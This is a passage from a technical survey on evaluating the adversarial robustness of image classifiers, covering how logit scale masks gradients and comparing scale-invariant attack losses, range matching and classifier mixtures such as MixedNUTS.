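In hypersphere embedding, the small margins come from the architecture. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scale the feature vector that enters the last layer to length 1, and do the same with each class's weight vector. Each logit is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1. (This defence is separate from the ResNet-110 in the opening example, whose logits were too large.)

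As with the tanh outputs of Tuna and colleagues, no class can get a probability above 45%, which is too low for effective training with the cross-entropy loss. During training, the method therefore subtracts a constant m = 0.2 from the correct class's cosine and multiplies all the cosines by s = 15. The deployed network uses neither constant, so a standard PGD attack computes its gradients from the unscaled cosines. With the gaps of 0.3 from the GAIRAT example, the runner-up has 14% of the wrong-class weight without scaling and would have 92% with s = 15.

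Pang and colleagues added hypersphere embedding (HE) to ordinary adversarial training and to TRADES. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a bound of 0.031.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With HE | TRADES | With HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% | 56.48% | 62.02% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% | 54.84% | 60.75% |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | 53.58% | 53.50% |

Under PGD, the gain is between five and six percentage points for both adversarial training and TRADES. Under FAB, which does not depend on the logit scale, the gain shrinks to about three points for adversarial training and disappears for TRADES.

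To check for masked gradients, Pang and colleagues also ran PGD with s and m restored. With 500 steps, the accuracy of adversarial training with HE fell from 57.59% to 52.54%, less than one point above the 51.63% without HE. The constant s must have caused nearly all of this drop, because subtracting m changes only the correct class's lead, and this change does not affect sign steps.

An ablation in the same paper also suggests that logit scale matters. Under 20-step PGD, adversarial training had 53.97% accuracy on its own, 54.46% with only the features normalised, 53.93% with only the weights normalised and 58.95% with both normalised. Normalising only one still allows large logits, because the other can grow, so the larger gain appeared only when the logits were bounded.

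The networks with HE still had some real robustness. AutoAttack left one with 53.16% accuracy and a larger one with 53.74%. Croce and Hein measured 53.42% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network by Rice and colleagues that does not use HE. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from adversarial training, and HE adds a few points at most. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked a published HE network, probably the larger one, with APGD, its accuracy was 61.62% with the cross-entropy loss and 55.44% with the margin loss. Changing the loss alone therefore removed most of the overestimate.

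### When the attack itself shrinks the logits

Schwinn and colleagues also found logits close to zero in a network that Jin and Rinard trained to keep its outputs similar for similar images. APGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy to 52.34%. When Schwinn and colleagues divided each image's logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplied the results by 10, the same attack reduced accuracy to 18.29%.

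Equal weighting of the wrong classes cannot explain most of this drop of 34 percentage points, although the drop looks like the clearest case of small logits hiding a weakness. The margin loss ignores all wrong classes except the strongest, and it still left 47.78%.

A more likely explanation is that an attack can reduce the margin by shrinking all the logits together. If an image's top two logits fall from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.03, the margin shrinks by 90%, but the decision is no closer to changing. This counts as progress under both the cross-entropy loss and the margin loss. It does not in the rescaled attack, because the published code recomputes the largest logit at every step and differentiates through the division. Multiplying the logits by a fixed constant would not solve the problem.

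Pang and colleagues make a similar argument about the length of the feature vector, which cannot affect the decision when the last layer has no bias term. When they attacked an ordinarily trained network with two steps of PGD, its accuracy was 50.37% without feature normalisation during the attack and 33.75% with it. Normalising the features also changes the logit scale, so this result does not isolate the effect of feature length.

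The Jin and Rinard network had almost no real robustness, whatever made the first attacks fail. Schwinn and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 1.03% using 200 steps, five restarts and a loss that combines rescaling with random noise.

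## Attack losses that do not depend on the scale

An evaluator can attack a network with a loss that does not depend on the scale of its logits, instead of rescaling them. With some losses, multiplying every logit by one constant leaves the attack's steps unchanged. With others, the steps also stay the same when the factor varies from image to image. The difference matters for networks like Jin and Rinard's, where an attack can shrink the margin by shrinking all the logits together.

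If a loss has the same value for the logits z and αz for every α > 0, then multiplying the logits by a positive factor does not change the loss at any image, even if the factor varies between images. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore unchanged too.

### The margin loss

The margin loss, also called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, compares two logits directly:

margin loss = max(z_i over i ≠ y) − z_y

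The loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Adding a constant to every logit does not change it, because the constant cancels. The loss has no exponential, so it cannot saturate.

Multiplying the logits by α multiplies the loss and its gradient by α. A sign step discards this factor. APGD does too, because it decides when to halve its step size by checking whether the loss has risen, not by how much. In exact arithmetic, both attacks therefore take the same steps at every logit scale. Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. With sign steps, this would require values outside the range of the number format, which in single precision runs from about 10^-45 to 10^38. Much smaller changes in scale matter if the attack uses the raw gradient or divides it by its norm plus a constant. The scale also matters in Carlini and Wagner's own l2 attack,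 which minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the loss. Larger logits give the loss more weight in this sum, so the attack has to search for a new constant.

The margin loss still depends on the logit scale when the scale varies between images, so an attack can improve the loss by shrinking all the logits together. The loss also uses only the runner-up among the incorrect classes, which may not be the easiest class to reach.

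### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to depend on neither scale nor shift. They divide the margin loss by another gap between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max(z_i over i ≠ y)) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here π1 and π3 are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by α doesn't change the loss, because α cancels between the numerator and denominator. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because the constant cancels within the numerator and within the denominator. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and positive for a misclassified one.

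The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Let r be the runner-up, s the third class, and ρ the ratio (z_y − z_r) / (z_y − z_s), which lies between 0 and 1 while the image is correctly classified. Differentiating gives

∇DLR = ( ∇z_r − (1 − ρ)∇z_y − ρ∇z_s ) / (z_y − z_s)

The attack raises the runner-up's logit and lowers those of the correct class and the third class, with weights 1 − ρ and ρ. For the logits (5, 3, 1), ρ is 0.5, so the two weights are equal. For (5, 1.1, 1), ρ is 0.975, so the attack mostly widens the gap between the second and third logits, and the correct class gets only 2.5% of the weight. Near the decision boundary, ρ approaches zero and the direction approaches that of the margin loss.

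DLR needs at least three classes, as does any useful attack loss that is invariant to both shifting and scaling the logits. With two classes, a shift-invariant loss can depend only on the difference between the two logits. If it is also scale-invariant, it can depend only on the sign of that difference, so it is constant on each side of the boundary and gives the attack no gradient.

The targeted version, which aims for a chosen class t, needs four classes:

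targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

With the original denominator, the loss would equal −1 whenever the correct class has the largest logit and the target class has the third largest. Replacing the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest avoids this.

Attacking several target classes can matter more than normalising the loss. For a CIFAR-10 network by Kim and Wang, Croce and Hein measured 48.41% accuracy under untargeted DLR with five restarts, and 35.93% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Targeting gave lower accuracy for 35 of the 36 networks they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

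### Why FAB does not depend on the scale

FAB's search uses only the geometry of the decision boundary and doesn't maximize a loss. Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same image for a classifier f, for αf with any α > 0, and for f + β with any constant β.

The proof follows the steps of the algorithm:

1. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class c and another class l by the points where the linearised difference f_l − f_c is zero. Multiplying the classifier by α multiplies both the difference and its gradient by α, so the same points satisfy the equation. A constant shift cancels in the difference.
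2. It picks the class with the nearest boundary, estimating each distance as |f_l − f_c| divided by the norm of ∇f_l − ∇f_c. The factor α cancels here too.
3. It projects the current image and the original image onto this approximate boundary and moves to a point between the projections, usually with a small overshoot. These operations involve only distances between images.
4. Once it has an adversarial image, it moves part of the way back toward the original and repeats the search. A final search interpolates between the two images using a ratio of logit differences, in which α cancels again.

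FAB works with two classes because it uses the distance to the decision boundary and doesn't need a loss that increases as the attack proceeds. But it is invariant only to scaling the logits by a constant. If the factor α varies with the image, the gradient of α(f_l − f_c) has an extra term, (f_l − f_c)∇α. This term is zero on the true boundary, where f_l = f_c, but elsewhere it tilts FAB's approximation of the boundary.

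Not all of FAB's successes come from this invariance. Croce and Hein used l2 perturbations of size at most 2 to attack an MNIST network trained to resist l∞ perturbations. With 100 restarts each, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 57.8% and FAB reduced it to 0.2%. Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to its using only the gradient's direction, but their l2 version of PGD also normalised the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which doesn't use the softmax, left accuracy at 64.4%, so saturation cannot be the whole explanation.

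FAB can also fail badly. On a CIFAR-10 network by Chan and colleagues, it left 58.13% accuracy, while APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 2.06%. The original version of FAB computes a gradient for every class at each step, which is impractical on ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore use a targeted version there and throughout AutoAttack.

### Replacing the logits with cosines

Other attacks keep the cross-entropy loss but normalise its inputs. SI-PGD, the attack from *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, starts one layer before the logits. A typical last layer computes each logit as the product of a feature vector and the class's weight vector, plus a bias. SI-PGD uses only the cosine of the angle θ_i between the two vectors and climbs the loss

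−log softmax(s · cos θ)_y, with s = 15

Rescaling the logits does not affect these cosines. They lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible margin is 30, well below the 103 at which the whole gradient rounds to zero in single precision. The margin can still exceed 16.6, where a standard softmax rounds the correct class's gradient term to zero, but only if the top two cosines differ by more than 1.1.

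The normalisation discards information that the classifier uses. Suppose one class has a weight vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the feature vector, and another has a weight vector of length 2 and a cosine of 0.5. With a feature vector of length 1 and no biases, their logits are 0.8 and 1.0. The network predicts the second class even though the first has the larger cosine, so the attack is increasing the loss of a slightly different classifier.

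In the paper's main comparison, on seven published CIFAR-10 defences, accuracy was 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points lower under SI-PGD than under PGD with cross-entropy. The margin loss achieved most of this additional reduction, and SI-PGD beat it by about half a point on average.

Results for ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES show more clearly when the cosines help. The table includes a version with hypersphere embedding, which makes the logits very small, and two versions of the paper's own defence, which trains on SI-PGD examples and adds a cosine loss.

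| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | SI-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.23% | 52.67% | 52.24% | 50.06% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 61.45% | 52.08% | 51.57% | 49.86% |
| With cosine loss, s = 15 | 58.73% | 53.56% | 54.77% | 50.60% |
| With cosine loss, s = 60 | 57.38% | 52.20% | 58.47% | 49.06% |

On the network with hypersphere embedding, SI-PGD reduced accuracy by nearly ten points more than the cross-entropy attack did. But a scale-invariant attack can still fail against a defence trained on it. On the network trained with the cosine loss at s = 60, SI-PGD was the weakest attack in the table, and the margin loss left accuracy more than six points lower. A plausible reason is that this network learned to resist changes in its cosines, while its decisions also depend on the lengths of the weight vectors and on the biases.

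### Jitter

Schwinn and colleagues normalise the logits themselves. Their Jitter loss applies the softmax after the same per-image rescaling that they used on the Jin and Rinard network:

ẑ = softmax(10 · z / max|z_i|)

The attack then increases the Euclidean distance between ẑ and the vector that gives the correct class a probability of 1. At every step it also adds random noise to ẑ to explore more wrong classes. Noise doesn't help with cross-entropy, which depends only on the correct class's probability. Once the network misclassifies an image, the attack divides the distance by the size of the perturbation to find smaller perturbations, and it keeps a new image only if the network misclassifies it too.

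Because the attack differentiates through the division, Jitter still works when the scale factor varies between images. On the Jin and Rinard network, accuracy was 21.33% under DLR and 7.54% under Jitter, the two losses with this property, compared with 47.78% under the margin loss. Adding the noise alone reduced accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%, so only part of Jitter's advantage comes from scale.

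However, Jitter is sensitive to adding the same constant to every logit. It normalises (5, 3, 1) to (10, 6, 2), but adding 95 to each logit gives (100, 98, 96), which it normalises to (10, 9.8, 9.6). The probabilities are then nearly equal, although the shift does not change the decision. A large constant in the last layer's biases could produce this effect. Subtracting the average logit before normalising would prevent it, but with only two classes this leaves no gradient, because the centred logits (a, −a) normalise to (10, −10) for every positive a.

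Schwinn and colleagues compared Jitter with the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses on 19 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 steps of APGD. Jitter lowered accuracy the most on every network. Its median lead over the next-best loss was about half a percentage point, though it led by 13.8 points on the Jin and Rinard network. They tuned Jitter's noise level for each network on 100 images, while the other losses needed no tuning. DLR with 200 steps and five restarts still did worse than Jitter with 100 steps and no restarts, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

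The noise seems to help by leading the attack to classes that other losses miss. On the MMA network, attacks with DLR never made the network misclassify an image as a car or a truck. Attacks with Jitter produced many more combinations of correct and wrong class, and reduced accuracy to 47.85%, compared with 51.29% for DLR.

### Fixing the margin

Yu and Xu turned their fixed-margin experiment into a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors". It is the cross-entropy loss applied to cz, where z is the logit vector, c = T/Δ and T is about 1. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies Δ by the same constant, so cz and the loss stay the same. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either.

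As in the experiment, the program must treat c as a constant when it differentiates, an operation called detaching. The product rule shows why the margin would otherwise give the attack no signal:

∇(cΔ) = c∇Δ + Δ∇c = T∇Δ/Δ − T∇Δ/Δ = 0

With c detached, the second term disappears and T∇Δ/Δ remains.

With three or more classes, the mistake is worse than a missing signal. For the logits (5, 3, 1) and T = 1, the loss has the following derivatives.

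| | Correct class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| c detached | −0.167 | 0.122 | 0.045 |
| c not detached | 0.045 | −0.090 | 0.045 |

If the scale factor is not detached from the gradient computation, the attack raises the correct class's logit and lowers the runner-up's. Rescaling fixes the margin between these two logits, so the attack can increase the loss only by shrinking the third class's gap to the correct class relative to the runner-up's gap. Widening the runner-up's gap does this.

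Detaching has two drawbacks. First, the loss value no longer measures progress. If the attack moves the logits from (5, 3, 1) to (5, 4, 1), the margin halves, but the loss falls from 0.408 to 0.327 because rescaling moves the third logit further below the first. This doesn't affect plain PGD, which doesn't use the loss value, but APGD would count this progress as failure and shorten its steps. An evaluator using APGD with this loss would have to measure progress by the margin instead.

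The other drawback is that the attack is not robust to a scale factor that varies between images. If the logits are α(x)z, the gradient contains a term that favors reducing α(x), as the gradient of the margin loss does. This attack would therefore probably do worse than Jitter on networks where an attack can shrink all the logits together. The program also needs a safeguard at the boundary, where Δ is zero and c is undefined.

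On the TRADES network, MIFPE's 53.42% is close to the best published figure of 53.08%, which comes from an ensemble that Yu and Xu say uses at least 4,900 steps. T-MIFPE, the later version by Yu and colleagues, recalculates T from the logits at every step, but this made no difference on this network.

### The losses at two scales

The table shows six losses for the logits (5, 3, 1), where the first class is correct, and for the same logits multiplied by 100. The Jitter values exclude the noise.

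| Loss | (5, 3, 1) | (500, 300, 100) | Tolerates a varying factor | Tolerates a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 1.4 × 10^-87 | No | Yes |
| Probability margin | −0.750 | −1, to 86 decimal places | No | Yes |
| Margin | −2 | −200 | No | Yes |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| MIFPE, T = 1 | 0.408 | 0.408 | No | Yes |
| Jitter | 0.026 | 0.026 | Yes | No |

The probability margin is the largest wrong-class probability minus the correct class's probability. An attack that maximises it uses the softmax, so it can saturate, as cross-entropy can. At ordinary scales, though, it weights the wrong classes differently. For logits (5, 3, 1), the third class receives 5.5% of the gradient weight on the wrong classes, compared with 11.9% under cross-entropy. This share falls to zero as the top two probabilities become equal. The attack therefore spreads its weight over several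 wrong classes when it is far from the boundary and concentrates on one as it gets close. An evaluator could fix the logit scale and keep this behaviour by normalising the logits first.

Adding two losses does not in general remove the dependence on scale, because the scale changes their relative weight. In a sum of cross-entropy and DLR, for example, DLR's gradient has the same length at every scale, while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks when the logits are very large or very small. The sum therefore behaves almost like DLR at both extremes. This protects the attack from saturation, but it means that cross-entropy contributes only at intermediate scales.

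### Results on 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and untargeted DLR on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average accuracy under APGD and under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the fixed-step attack that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
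| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Under APGD, the margin loss is on average 4.5 percentage points ahead of cross-entropy, but about 2.9 of those points come from two networks with enormous logits, the neural level sets network and Pang and colleagues' ResNet-110. For a typical network, the choice of loss matters much less than the average suggests.

DLR's lead over the margin loss also comes from three networks, two by Wang and Zhang and one by Zhang and Xu. On the other 40, the margin loss was ahead by about 0.4 points on average. Individual results for PGD with momentum show how much the ranking varies.

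| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-110 | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| Neural level sets | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 54.03% | 54.16% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 60.58% | 61.61% | 63.00% |

On the two networks with very large logits, the margin loss did at least as well as DLR, as expected if sign steps remove a constant factor. DLR did better than the margin loss on other networks, such as Wang and Zhang's. On those networks, DLR's denominator may prevent an attack from shrinking all the logits together, as it seems to on the Jin and Rinard network, but Croce and Hein did not measure this.

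DLR can also be harder to maximize. On the neural level sets network, its result ranged from 44.45% to 57.45% across six combinations of step size and momentum, while the margin loss stayed between 40.21% and 42.30%. On this network, the step size therefore mattered far more for DLR, which is fully independent of scale, than for the margin loss.

Croce and Hein still prefer DLR because its failures are less severe. When they took the best result for each loss on each network, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better.

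### Where cross-entropy still succeeds

For the last two networks in the table, cross-entropy was the best of the three losses by about one percentage point. Schwinn and colleagues also found that it beat both the margin loss and DLR on four of their 19 networks. This may be because cross-entropy depends on the logits of all the wrong classes when the logit scale is moderate, while the other two losses depend on only two or three logits.

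Cross-entropy has a clearer advantage against defences with random components, whose output for the same image changes from one run to the next. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases, and in all of them APGD lowered accuracy further with cross-entropy than with untargeted DLR. On one network by Grathwohl and colleagues, accuracy fell to 7.19% with cross-entropy and 12.63% with DLR.

They explain that maximizing cross-entropy keeps reducing the network's confidence in the correct class, which helps when a single misclassification isn't enough. A loss that doesn't depend on the scale can't reward the resulting safety margin. DLR has the same value whether the wrong class leads by 0.01 or 10, provided the other gaps grow in proportion. If the defence's randomness shifts the logits by about 1, only the larger lead is likely to survive another run.

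The two losses also find different adversarial examples. For a randomised defence by Yang and colleagues, accuracy was 21.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 24.3% under the DLR attack, but the network classified only 18.2% of the images correctly under both. Croce and Hein ran no other attacks on this network, so the improvement must come from combining the two losses.

On the deterministic networks, APGD with targeted DLR was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack in AutoAttack. The largest shortfall was 89 points for cross-entropy, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack. Targeted DLR is therefore the safest choice for an evaluator who can run only one of the four. AutoAttack also includes cross-entropy, because a second loss can only lower the measured accuracy, and cross-entropy is often the stronger loss on randomised defences.

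## Matching a modified classifier's logit range to the original's

Researchers often modify a trained classifier and then test whether it has become more robust. They may replace its output layer, apply a function to its logits or mix its output with that of another model. Any of these changes can alter the logit scale. Robustness measured with PGD on the cross-entropy loss may then increase even if the same images fool both versions.

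A scale-invariant loss avoids this problem, but an evaluator may need to keep the cross-entropy loss, for example to repeat an attack already run on the original classifier. The evaluator can then use range matching, which means rescaling the modified classifier's logits to the size of the original's before attacking both.

### The matching procedure

1. Choose clean test images that both classifiers label correctly. Record the original's top-two margin on each image, and note the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
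2. Record the same statistics for the modified classifier on the same images.
3. Divide the original's median margin by the modified classifier's. The result is one positive constant, c, for the whole test set.
4. Multiply the modified classifier's final logits by c, after every other operation.
5. Run the test set through the rescaled classifier and confirm that no prediction has changed. If one has, the multiplication is probably in the wrong place, or rounding has created a tie.
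6. Attack both classifiers with the same loss, perturbation bound, step size, number of steps and restarts.
7. Take the adversarial images found on the rescaled classifier and run them through the modified classifier without the constant. They should all fool it too.

The statistics cover only images that both classifiers get right. Margins tend to be smaller on misclassified images, so including them would let a difference in accuracy shift the medians. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports the gap between the two largest probabilities for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the gap averaged 0.854 when the network was right and 0.434 when it was wrong.

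Logit statistics can reveal a problem before any attack is run. Schwinn and colleagues compared the logits, confidence and gradient geometry of 19 CIFAR-10 networks on clean images and found four irregular. One had very large logits. Two had logits so close to zero that no class ever reached a probability of 0.51, while the other networks were sometimes almost certain. The fourth was unusually confident and had irregular gradients. Standard PGD overestimated the robust accuracy of all four by more than seven percentage points compared with stronger attacks, and was considerably more accurate for the other 15. However, they identified the four by comparing distributions, so the result does not show how large a difference in scale is harmless.

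The mechanism is the main support for range matching, since the closest published experiments, on the neural level sets network and GAIRAT, rescale a single classifier to strengthen an attack on it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues call their attack suboptimal because it depends on a single constant that the attacker has to search for. Matching provides a constant without a search, but it may not be the one that makes the attack strongest, so it is useful to repeat the attack at several scales.

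### Margins and ranges

Matching the margin is better than matching the range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest logits. The table compares two logit vectors, and the first class is correct in both.

| | (10, 9.9, −10) | (10, −10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 | 20 |
| Largest absolute logit | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Top-two margin | 0.1 | 20 |
| Total probability of the wrong classes | 0.475 | 4 × 10^-9 |

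Apart from the multiplier, the total probability of the wrong classes determines the length of the cross-entropy gradient. This probability differs by a factor of more than 100 million between the two vectors. In single precision with a standard softmax, the gradient term that lowers the correct class's logit also becomes zero for the second vector, because its margin is above 16.6. An evaluator who compared only the ranges would conclude the logits already matched.

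Dividing by the standard deviation does not equalise margins either. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which combines an accurate classifier with a robust one, standardises the robust classifier's logits for each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This removes the overall scale, but the resulting margin depends on the other logits. The paper's examples, (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (−2, 1, 1.1), both have a margin of 0.1 before standardisation, but margins of 1.22 and 0.07 afterwards.

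They also found that standardised ImageNet classifiers had larger gaps between their top two probabilities than standardised CIFAR classifiers. They infer that ImageNet classifiers often have no strong competing class. The number of classes may also contribute, because the largest possible margin after standardising K logits is K/√(K − 1), which is 3.3 for ten classes and 10.1 for 100. On ImageNet they used the mean and variance of the top 250 classes, which allows margins up to 15.8.

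### A cosine-similarity output layer

Suppose someone replaces a classifier's last layer with one that outputs cosines, as in hypersphere embedding. If the original's median margin is 4 and the new classifier's is 0.05, the matching constant is 4/0.05 = 80.

An image with the median margin in a ten-class problem illustrates the effect on the gradient. In this example, the runner-up is one margin below the correct class, and the other eight classes are one margin below the runner-up. The table includes a constant of 7.5, which an evaluator might choose by comparing ranges if the original's logits ran from −5 to 10 and the cosines could run from −1 to 1.

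| Logits | Margin | Correct class's probability | Runner-up's share of the wrong-class weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 98% | 87% |
| Cosines | 0.05 | 11% | 12% |
| Cosines × 7.5 | 0.375 | 18% | 15% |
| Cosines × 80 | 4 | 98% | 87% |

With the unscaled cosines, PGD gives the nine wrong classes almost equal weight. Matching the ranges barely improves this, but matching the margins restores the original's weighting. The multiplier used in training might not match the original either. With hypersphere embedding's multiplier of 15, the median margin would be only 0.75.

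Multiplying by 80 also enlarges the margins of the most confident images, raising any cosine margin above about 0.21 to more than 16.6. The 95th percentile from the second step shows whether this affects many images. If it does, the evaluator can use double precision, which raises the limit to a cosine margin of about 0.46, or subtract the largest logit before computing the loss.

CLIP-style classifiers have a similar output layer. They compute the cosine between an image's features and the features of each class's text description, then multiply it by a constant learned in training. Suppose this constant is 100, there are 1,000 classes, and every wrong class except the runner-up has a cosine 0.05 below the runner-up's. The runner-up then gets 13% of the wrong-class weight with the constant and 0.1% without it.

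An evaluator who builds a classifier from the image and text encoders could easily leave out the constant, and PGD would then follow an almost evenly weighted gradient. This is a prediction from the mechanism and doesn't show that the omission has distorted any published result. Attacking one such classifier with and without its constant would measure the effect.

### Limits of a single constant

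Matching does not help if the original's logits already defeat the attack. The neural level sets network, for example, typically has margins between 5,000 and 25,000. If a replacement output layer produced margins of about 4, matching would multiply the new logits by several thousand, and PGD would then fail on both networks. Both would keep roughly their clean accuracy under attack, so the comparison would look fair but would not measure robustness. Rescaling both classifiers to a median margin of a few units is better. Yu and Xu found that the attack on a TRADES network was strongest with a margin near 1.

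A single constant also cannot match the margin on every image. An evaluator could instead scale each image's logits so that their margin equals the target value, as the MIFPE loss does, but must then detach the scaling factor in the same way.

The modified classifier may itself contain a factor that varies with the image, such as a temperature that another network predicts. The attack can then lower the final margin by shrinking the factor, without bringing the image closer to a different decision. Detaching the factor prevents this.

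However, detaching is not right for every normalisation. When Schwinn and colleagues divide by the largest absolute logit, the margin can still change, so the attack can differentiate through the division.

A random factor, as in *Random Logit Scaling*, makes the median margin change from one run to the next, so a white-box evaluator should remove the factor before recording any margins.

### Mixtures of classifiers

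When the modified classifier is a mixture of two models, the evaluator can safely rescale only the final output. Adaptive smoothing, the method of Bai and colleagues (2023), mixes the probabilities of a standard classifier with those of a robust one. For class i, the mixture's logit is

log( (1 − b) · p_i + b · r_i )

where p_i is the standard classifier's probability, r_i is the robust classifier's and b is the weight of the robust classifier.

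Suppose there are two classes and b is 0.6. The standard classifier gives all its probability to the second class, and the robust classifier has logits of 1 and 0. The robust classifier's probabilities are then 0.731 and 0.269, and the mixture gives 0.439 to the first class and 0.561 to the second. Doubling the robust classifier's logits to 2 and 0 changes the mixture's probabilities to 0.528 and 0.472, so the mixture now chooses the first class, although neither classifier's own decision has changed.

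Bai and colleagues prove that if b is at least one half, a mixture of this kind keeps the robust classifier's decision whenever that classifier's top probability exceeds every other by at least (1 − b)/b. In the example, the required gap is 0.667. The robust classifier's gap is 0.462 with its original logits and 0.762 with the doubled ones, so only the doubled logits meet the condition. Rescaling one member therefore changes which images the mixture classifies correctly, with or without an attack.

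They use this effect deliberately. They report that enlarging the standard classifier's logits and shrinking the robust classifier's can improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Any resulting change in robust accuracy may be real, and an evaluator who rescaled one member's logits would be testing a different classifier.

The logarithm in their formula also prevents the common mistake of applying softmax twice. Most attack software expects logits and applies a softmax to them, so if a mixture outputs probabilities, the attack applies a second softmax, which Bai and colleagues warn can mask gradients.

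For example, a single classifier with logits (5, 3, 1) gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If an attack treats these probabilities as logits, the margin between the top two classes shrinks from 2 to 0.75. With ten classes, applying softmax a second time can never give any class more than 23%. Taking the logarithms of the probabilities gives −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143, which restores the margin of 2.

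Multiplying the probabilities by a constant would also enlarge the margin, but it would not fix saturation in the inner softmax. If that softmax has rounded a probability to exactly 1, its gradient is zero, and multiplying by a constant leaves it zero. For the same reason, the program should compute the logarithm directly from the members' logits, not from their rounded probabilities.

Bai and colleagues do not describe matching the mixture's logits to the robust classifier's. They do check for gradient masking by transferring adversarial images from each member classifier to the mixture. With b above 0.55, these images fooled the mixture less often than images made with the mixture's own gradient, as one would expect if that gradient is useful to an attacker.

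### MixedNUTS and its substitute gradient

MixedNUTS shows why a nonlinear change to the logits can need more than rescaling. Bai and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that robust classifiers are more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong. They widen this difference by transforming the robust classifier's logits before mixing. On CIFAR-100, the transformation has three steps:

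1. Standardise the image's logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Subtract 2.14 and apply GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative numbers toward zero.
3. Raise the absolute value of each result to the power 3.57, restore the sign and multiply by 0.612.

These numbers come from a grid search for values that give high clean accuracy while keeping about 98.5% of the robust classifier's robust accuracy. The table shows what the transformation does to three pairs of leading logits that have the same margin after standardisation.

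| Top two standardised logits | After the transformation | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.16 and about 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 and 3 | 5.0 and 0.16 | 4.8 |
| 7 and 6 | 173 and 76 | 97 |

No single constant can undo this, because one that brought the margin of 97 down to 4 would also shrink the margin of 0.16 to less than 0.01.

The transformation almost never changes the robust classifier's decisions. The classifier's clean accuracy stayed at 75.22% on CIFAR-100 and went from 93.27% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10. The mixture's decisions do change, because they depend on the robust classifier's confidence.

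Bai and colleagues set the standard classifier's temperature to zero, the limit of an infinitely large logit multiplier, which gives all the probability to the top class. This had a small effect on robustness. They tested 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, adjusting the mixing weight to keep clean accuracy at 82.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.3% at a temperature of 1, 41.4% at 0.5 and 41.6% at zero, a difference of three images.

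At a temperature of zero, the standard classifier has no useful gradient because its output stays constant until its decision changes, then jumps. The robust classifier can also lose its gradient, either because GELU is almost flat near some inputs or because the transformed logits saturate the softmax.

This loss of gradient may not show in the mixture's final logits. On CIFAR-100, the robust classifier has a weight of 0.986, so once an attack has fooled the standard classifier, the final margin for the correct class is at most log(0.986/0.014), or about 4.25. An image whose transformed margin is 97 therefore has an ordinary final margin, even though almost no gradient reaches it through either classifier. Range matching would not detect the problem, and rescaling the final output would not restore the gradient.

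Bai and colleagues restore it with a substitute mixture that the attack can differentiate. For class i, its logit is

log( (1 − b') · p_i + 0.9 · b' · r_i + 0.1 · b' · t_i )

Here p_i is the standard classifier's probability at a temperature of 1, r_i and t_i are the robust classifier's probabilities without and with the transformation, and b' is a recalculated mixing weight. Most of the robust classifier's gradient therefore bypasses the transformation, but the remaining tenth still reflects its effect. The gradient-based parts of AutoAttack follow the substitute's gradient, but an image counts as adversarial only if it fools the real mixture. Square Attack queries the real mixture directly.

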